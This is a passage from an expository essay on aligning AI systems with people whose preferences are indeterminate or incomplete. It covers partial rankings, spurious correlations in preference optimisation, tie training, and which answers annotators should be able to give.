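Alpha would be treating Omega as a different person if he refused every offer, however much Omega stood to gain, and as himself if he accepted every offer. Either policy conflicts with the claim that it is indeterminate who Omega is. Alpha could also accept only offers above a certain size, but Williams argues that this policy fits best with theories in which truth comes in degrees, which he thinks many philosophers have reason to reject. The remaining policy is to sometimes accept and sometimes refuse the same offer. Williams explains that this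 could be rational if Alpha arbitrarily picks one answer to who Omega is and does what would be best if it were correct. Someone choosing among C, D and M would likewise pick an admissible weight and act on it, and so would never choose M.

Picking a new weight for each choice can leave someone worse off. Suppose a resident whose admissible weights run from 0.4 to 0.7 has C. Acting on 0.4, they swap it for D, which is worth 7 where C is worth 6. Later, acting on 0.7, they swap D for (8.5, 4), which is worth 7.15 where D is worth 5.5. They now have a life worse than C at every admissible weight. Williams's solution is to let each choice limit later ones. Having put D above C, the resident must stick to weights below 1/2, and none of those favours the second swap.

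There are two ways to understand this limit. The resident might remain undecided and keep track of past choices to avoid conflicts, or they might have made up their mind by choosing. Williams calls the second possibility "mind-making", and it is close to the view that a preference forms when the features stop being correlated. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Sarah Moss objects to his theory and defends the view that no requirement of rationality is essentially about how a person's attitudes fit together over time. Mind-making seems easier to reconcile with this view than record-keeping does, since a resident who has made up their mind has a reason in their present attitudes to refuse the second swap.

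*Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams 2017) extends the discussion to morality. In one example, someone chooses between giving a bag of goods to a homeless charity and giving it to an arts charity. It may be clear how much good each gift would do, but there may be no fact about how much art is worth one fewer night on the street, which is much like having no w. Williams compares three kinds of theory: those that treat indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty, those that revise classical logic, and mind-making. If a theory of the first kind is right, a program could go back to maximising expected reward. Ruth Chang would reply that hard choices aren't indeterminate. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams answers that the features she finds in hard choices also appear in indeterminate cases where no values conflict.

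Even if Williams is right about people choosing for themselves, the resident hasn't decided anything when a program picks the weight. This is like a waiter who sees that a diner can't decide and chooses a dish for him. The diner might not mind, but few people would want someone else to decide how they live in the same way.

### Objectives with gaps

A system could instead use a *partial ranking*, which puts one option above another only if it is better on every admissible reading. The system leaves other pairs unranked and asks people to decide between them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests several ways to represent incomplete preferences, including partial rankings, lists of scores and ranges. If every weight is admissible, C's range is 4 to 9. But ranges can hide a clear preference. A slightly improved C of (9.1, 4) would have a range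 of 4 to 9.1, which overlaps with C's range even though the improved option is at least as good on every reading and better on all but one. The system therefore has to compare options separately on each reading.

If every weight from 0 to 1 is admissible, the partial ranking leaves C, D and M all open. M stays because neither C nor D beats it on every reading, although on each reading at least one of them does. The rule that allowed only options that are best on some reading would have removed M before the resident saw it. If an option scoring (6.5, 6.5) were available, the partial ranking would also remove M.

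*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a system assisting a person with competing values needs a list of payoffs instead of a single number. It also criticises how developers collect preference data. They usually make people pick one option and don't let them say that two can't be compared, which can make a perfectly rational person look irrational. A resident who can't rank C and D, for example, might pick each about half the time, and a Bradley–Terry analysis would give an estimate of 1/2 for w. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) notes that behaviour rarely shows whether a person can't rank two options, considers them equally good, or is unsure which is better.

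The main practical difficulty is that a partial ranking might leave many choices open. Suppose each outcome has n independent features and any weighting of them is admissible. One of two random outcomes beats the other on every feature with probability 2/2ⁿ, which leaves half of all pairs open with two features and 99.8% with ten. Narrowing the range of admissible weights would help. But a system that acts thousands of times a day would still need a default for when nobody answers, such as leaving things as they are, and people would have to choose that default too.

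### What "misaligned" can mean

If the resident has a true weight, a system is misaligned with them when it pursues a reward with a different weight, even if nobody could ever detect this. A bad result doesn't prove misalignment. Suppose w is 0.3, and a program that treated every weight as equally likely chose C, which is worth 5.5, when D would have been worth 7.5. That program was designed to maximise the right reward and was unlucky. A program with a built-in weight of 0.9 would also have chosen C, but it would keep making the same mistake after learning that w was 0.3.

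Without a true weight, the clearest failure is to choose an option when another is better on every admissible reading. Choosing M from C, D and M is harder to classify. On every weight, either C or D is better than M, so the program definitely didn't choose the best option, but neither C nor D is definitely better than M. Whether to call this misaligned depends on the rule. Someone who follows Williams would object to M, while someone who wanted protection against the worst reading would have asked for it. If the program's objective is a partial ranking, it could fail simply by choosing C without asking. No other option was definitely better than C, so the fault would be that the program decided for the resident.

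Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find it unclear what alignment with a person's preferences means when those preferences change or conflict across contexts. They propose judging a system by standards for its role, such as those of a good assistant, that the people affected would agree on. A good assistant probably wouldn't choose between C and D for someone without asking. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* objects that standards for a role can also conflict with no way to rank them, so the same difficulty arises again.

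Armstrong said in a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, that there is no "true essence of human value" for alignment to reach. He concluded that theory neither guarantees that alignment will succeed nor shows that it must fail. His example of success was the claim that "all men are created equal", which people eventually extended to votes for women. The people who wrote the phrase hadn't intended that, but he thinks one can trace a fairly direct path from their words to the suffragettes.

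## Training data that separate the features

If a program doesn't have to choose a life for the resident today, its engineers can first collect or construct cases in which E and L differ. Someone still has to judge those cases, and each method depends on a different assumption about what that person can say.

### Several predictors for the same labels

Suppose a set of photographs contains only cows on grass and camels on sand. A program that learns to separate the two groups may be recognising the animals or the backgrounds, and more photographs of the same kind wouldn't show which. Stuart Armstrong uses this example to explain an approach that involves training several predictors that fit the labels using different features, then asking a person which one they wanted.

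*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains several predictors on the labelled pictures and penalises them for agreeing about a second, unlabelled set. That set has to include exceptions, such as a cow on a beach. Ideally, one predictor relies on the animal and another on the ground, and a few extra labels are enough to choose between them. The paper tests this on three standard datasets, altered so that the misleading feature predicted every label. *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which also trains predictors to disagree, reports that several earlier methods did no better than ordinary training when the correlation was perfect.

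For the resident, the labelled cases would be lives with equal scores, and the unlabelled ones would include C = (9, 4) and D = (4, 9). Reward functions with w = 1 and w = 0 would fit the labelled cases and disagree about the unlabelled ones, but so would functions with w = 0.6 and w = 0.4. If the resident picks C, this shows only that w is above 1/2. Keeping the function with w = 1 on that evidence would be a mistake, because it scores (9, 1) above (8, 8), while the function with w = 0.6 ranks them the other way.

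*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) describes another method, which compares how predictors respond to small changes in the training cases. At (5, 5), raising E slightly raises the predicted reward by w times as much, and raising L slightly raises it by 1 − w times as much. Two predictors respond most differently when one has w = 1 and the other has w = 0, so this method could produce an E predictor and an L predictor without using C or D. But it would produce the same two predictors whatever the resident wanted, so they are only candidates.

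Choosing between candidates works well if the person had cows in mind all along. Armstrong acknowledges that the second step may have no clear answer, and gives the example of finding the right way to extend "liberty" to new situations. If the resident's admissible weights run from 0.4 to 0.7, no single predictor is right, including the E and L predictors. The first step would still be useful for finding pairs like C and D that someone needs to think about.

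### Pairs that differ in one respect

Engineers can also make the missing cases themselves, which researchers call *counterfactual data augmentation*. In *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020) found pairs of examples in existing collections of images and text that differ as little as possible but have different labels. They used the difference between the two examples in each pair to teach networks what their answers should depend on. The networks did better on test data that differed from the training data.

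*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. A language model first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of those qualities, and the reward model is trained to score the better version higher. Other pairs put two existing answers under an unrelated question. For example, neither a long nor a short answer about the French Revolution helps someone who asked how to boil an egg, so the reward model is trained to score them equally. This makes it less likely to reward length or formatting, without anyone having to list such features in advance. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%.

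Srivastava and colleagues assume that the true reward depends only on the qualities that matter, and they use a language model to identify those qualities. For the resident, the language model would have to list E, L or both. If it listed both, the new pairs would rank (6, 5) and (5, 6) above (5, 5). Both rankings are correct for every w strictly between 0 and 1, so they show that both features count but not how much. The resident's own choices would be more informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a weight of 0.7 picks (6, 5) over (5, 5) about 67% of the time but (5, 6) over (5, 5) only about 57% of the time. That difference disappears if the improved version always gets the winning label.

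### Why more data of the same kind doesn't help

Developers often train chatbots with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and no separate reward model. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple version in which each answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. Some features are causal, meaning they determine how good the answer is, and others are spurious, like length or flattery. DPO adjusts the weights so that the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

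Take one feature of each kind, and subtract the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's. Scale both features so that the average squared difference is 1, and let ρ be the average product of the two differences, which measures how closely they go together. Let m_c and m_s be the average leads of the chosen answers on the causal and spurious features. If training changes the scores only slightly, the changes in the two weights, θ_c and θ_s, satisfy

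θ_c + ρθ_s = k m_c

ρθ_c + θ_s = k m_s

where k is a positive constant. Solving for the spurious weight gives

θ_s = k(m_s − ρm_c) / (1 − ρ²)

The number of pairs doesn't appear in this formula, so more data from the same source would only make the estimates of the same averages more precise. The spurious weight is zero only if m_s = ρm_c, meaning that chosen answers exceed rejected ones on the spurious feature by exactly as much as its correlation with the causal feature predicts. Moya and colleagues prove a version of this result for any number of features and conclude that spurious weights are "generically" not zero.

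The exception, m_s = ρm_c, holds when the reward gaps are small, people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and their reward depends only on the causal feature. The theorem therefore applies when the spurious feature helps to predict the choice even after accounting for the causal one, and it doesn't show that DPO learns spurious features from ideal data. The spurious feature could help because people slightly favour long answers, or because the program measures quality imperfectly. Both seem likely in practice, and a high correlation increases their effect. At ρ = 0.99, the formula divides by about 0.02, which multiplies any difference between m_s and ρm_c by about 50.

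At ρ = 1, the formula divides by zero. The two equations become one, which determines only the sum of the weights, just as choices between lives with equal scores determine only a + b. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that no spurious feature is perfectly correlated with true value.

### Tie training

Moya and colleagues propose *tie training* as a remedy. They add pairs of equally good options that differ in their spurious features, randomly label one option as preferred in half of the pairs and the other option in the rest, and leave DPO itself unchanged.

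Suppose the program scores one of the tied options 2 points higher than the other. Under the standard formula, the loss is 0.13 when a label agrees with the program and 2.13 when it disagrees, for an average of 1.13. If the program scored the two options equally, the loss would be 0.69 for every label. Training therefore pushes the scores together. Since the options have the same causal features, the program can only bring their scores closer by relying less on the spurious ones.

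Let t be the share of ties in the data, and suppose that the average squared difference on the spurious features is r times as large in the ties as in the ordinary pairs. Under some simplifying assumptions, tie training reduces the spurious weight to at most

(1 − t) / (1 − t + rt)

of its previous size. If r is 5, this is 64% when a tenth of the pairs are ties and 32% when three tenths are. In the two-feature example, ties also help when ρ is 1. The ordinary pairs then determine the sum of the weights, and any share of ties brings the spurious one to zero.

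After checking the theory on linear models, Moya and colleagues tested the method on a small neural network. When they reversed the correlation, a network trained without ties was right about 25% of the time, and increasing the training set to 128,000 pairs didn't help. When ties made up a quarter of the training data, accuracy rose to about 70%.

They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to recommend one of two invented hotels. Features such as price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size and number of employees were spurious features, which did not affect quality but had a correlation of 0.99 with it in training. Ties were pairs of almost equally good hotels. In "informative" ties, one hotel got the best spurious features and the other got the worst. In "uninformative" ties, the spurious features still followed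 quality, so they differed little between the two hotels.

| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

A model that relied only on the spurious features would have got nearly every answer wrong in the last column, so this model must have learned something about quality from ordinary training. The ties also gave the model more data, but that can't explain the whole improvement, because both kinds of tie added the same number of pairs. In another test with five runs per setting, making half the data ties raised accuracy by 22 points, and about half of that gain came from the first 10% of ties.

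The researchers could construct ties, or pairs of equally good hotels, because they had decided what made a hotel good. A real traveller might care about the age of the building. Moya and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to identify the spurious features, which is an advantage when there are thousands. But someone has to know what matters in order to recognise when two options are equally good.

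We don't have this knowledge for E and L. If we label (5, 3) and (5, 8) a tie, we assume that L doesn't matter, so w is 1. If we label (3, 5) and (8, 5) a tie, we assume that E doesn't matter, so w is 0. Similarly, if a judge labels lives as ties when they score equally at a weight of 0.3, training on those labels gives the program a weight of 0.3. This is a good way to teach the program the resident's weight if the resident is the judge and has that weight, but with another judge, the program learns the wrong person's weight.

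### Choosing which ties to use

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to this work, looks for ways to get the same benefit from fewer ties. A tie has no effect if the program already scores its two options equally. Otherwise, the strength of its push is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the gap between the scores, so it grows with the gap but levels off when the gap is large. The effect also depends on the direction of the push and on how strongly the rest of the data counteract it. Some ties even increase a program's reliance on spurious features.

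One selection rule estimates the whole effect of each tie, which takes a lot of computation. Another needs less computation because it picks the ties with the largest gaps. The paper proves that this second rule is the best on average among rules that use only the gaps, if the differences between tied options follow a bell curve matching the ordinary data. In hotel tests with the correlation reversed, 500 ties chosen by the largest-gap rule gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In another task, the model had to prefer the safer of two answers, which usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy there was 68.4% with the largest-gap rule and 59.3% with random ties.

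These experiments started with reliable ties, made by changing only features that the researchers had decided were irrelevant. When people declare the ties, a large gap between the program's two scores could also mean that the label is wrong. Suppose a resident can't rank C and D and calls them a tie. A program with a weight of 0.9 scores C at 8.5 and D at 4.5, so the rule that favours large gaps would probably select that pair early. Training on it would then push the program towards a weight of 1/2, which the resident never had.

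### Telling a tie from a pair that can't be ranked

Someone who can't rank C and D might still choose "equally good" if the form has no better option, although that answer asserts that w = 1/2. The *small-improvement test* can reveal the difference, because a small improvement always breaks a tie but may leave an unrankable pair unranked. Improve C slightly, to (9.5, 4), and ask again:

| | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
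|---|---|---|---|
| C = (9, 4) | 6 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Improved C = (9.5, 4) | 6.2 | 6.75 | 7.85 |
| D = (4, 9) | 7 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

D still wins at a weight of 0.4. Raising E to its maximum of 10 wouldn't change that, because (10, 4) would score only 6.4.

A person might fail to prefer the improved C for other reasons. They might not notice the improvement, which we can check by asking them to compare the improved C with the original. Or they might have slightly preferred D from the start, so we should also improve D, to (4, 9.5), and compare it with the original C. The improved C beats the original D if w is above 0.476, and the improved D beats the original C if w is below 0.524, so every weight favors at least one of the improved options. If someone notices both improvements but prefers neither improved option in these comparisons, their answers don't fit any single weight that they know and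 apply.

The test can't rule out that they have a weight but are unsure of it. It may help to ask them what would settle the question. They may be unsure if they want to know more about what the two lives are like, but they are more likely to have no ranking if they say they know enough and still can't rank them.

Forcing people to pick would make the test much harder to run. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a weight of exactly 1/2 would pick the improved C over D only 56% of the time. Distinguishing this reliably from a coin toss would take about 500 answers. Nobody could answer the same question that many times without remembering earlier answers or perhaps forming a preference.

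### What annotators should be able to say

Annotators, the people who label training data, therefore need at least five possible answers, each with a different use in training:

| Answer | What it says about the admissible weights | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| The first is better | the first scores higher on all of them | ordinary pair |
| The second is better | the second scores higher on all of them | ordinary pair |
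| They are equally good | the two score the same on all of them | tie with balanced labels |
| I can't rank them | each scores higher on at least one | keep both rankings open |
| I don't know yet | nothing so far | ask again with more information |

When people can't rank a pair, recording that fact keeps information that omitting or mislabelling the pair would lose. If such pairs were left out, the program would still arrive at some weight, but its starting values or a penalty on large weights would determine that weight.

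Suppose the resident prefers C to (5.5, 5.5) and prefers (8, 8) to C, but can't rank C against D or against (7, 7). The two preferences put every admissible weight between 0.3 and 0.8. The other two answers show that at least one admissible weight is below 0.5 and at least one is above 0.6. A program could therefore learn a rough range without choosing a number inside it. If the form had recorded the last two answers as ties, the first would have implied a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 0.6, and training would have produced a compromise between them.

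The methods that train several predictors could use these labels directly. Engineers would train the predictors to agree wherever the resident has a preference and to disagree about the pairs the resident can't rank, then keep all the predictors instead of asking the resident to choose one. Disagreement among the predictors about a new pair would be a reason to consult the resident. This would work only if the predictors were varied enough to cover the admissible range, which would be difficult with thousands of features.

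Some annotators would probably say "I can't rank them" to avoid thinking. Engineers could include pairs with an obvious answer, such as (8, 8) and (5, 5), and count the answers of annotators who say they can't rank those less heavily. The dataset should also record who gave each answer, and the wording and order of the questions. If half the annotators have a weight of 0.3 and the other half have a weight of 0.7, their pooled choices between C and D will split evenly, even though no annotator considers the two lives equally good or impossible to rank.
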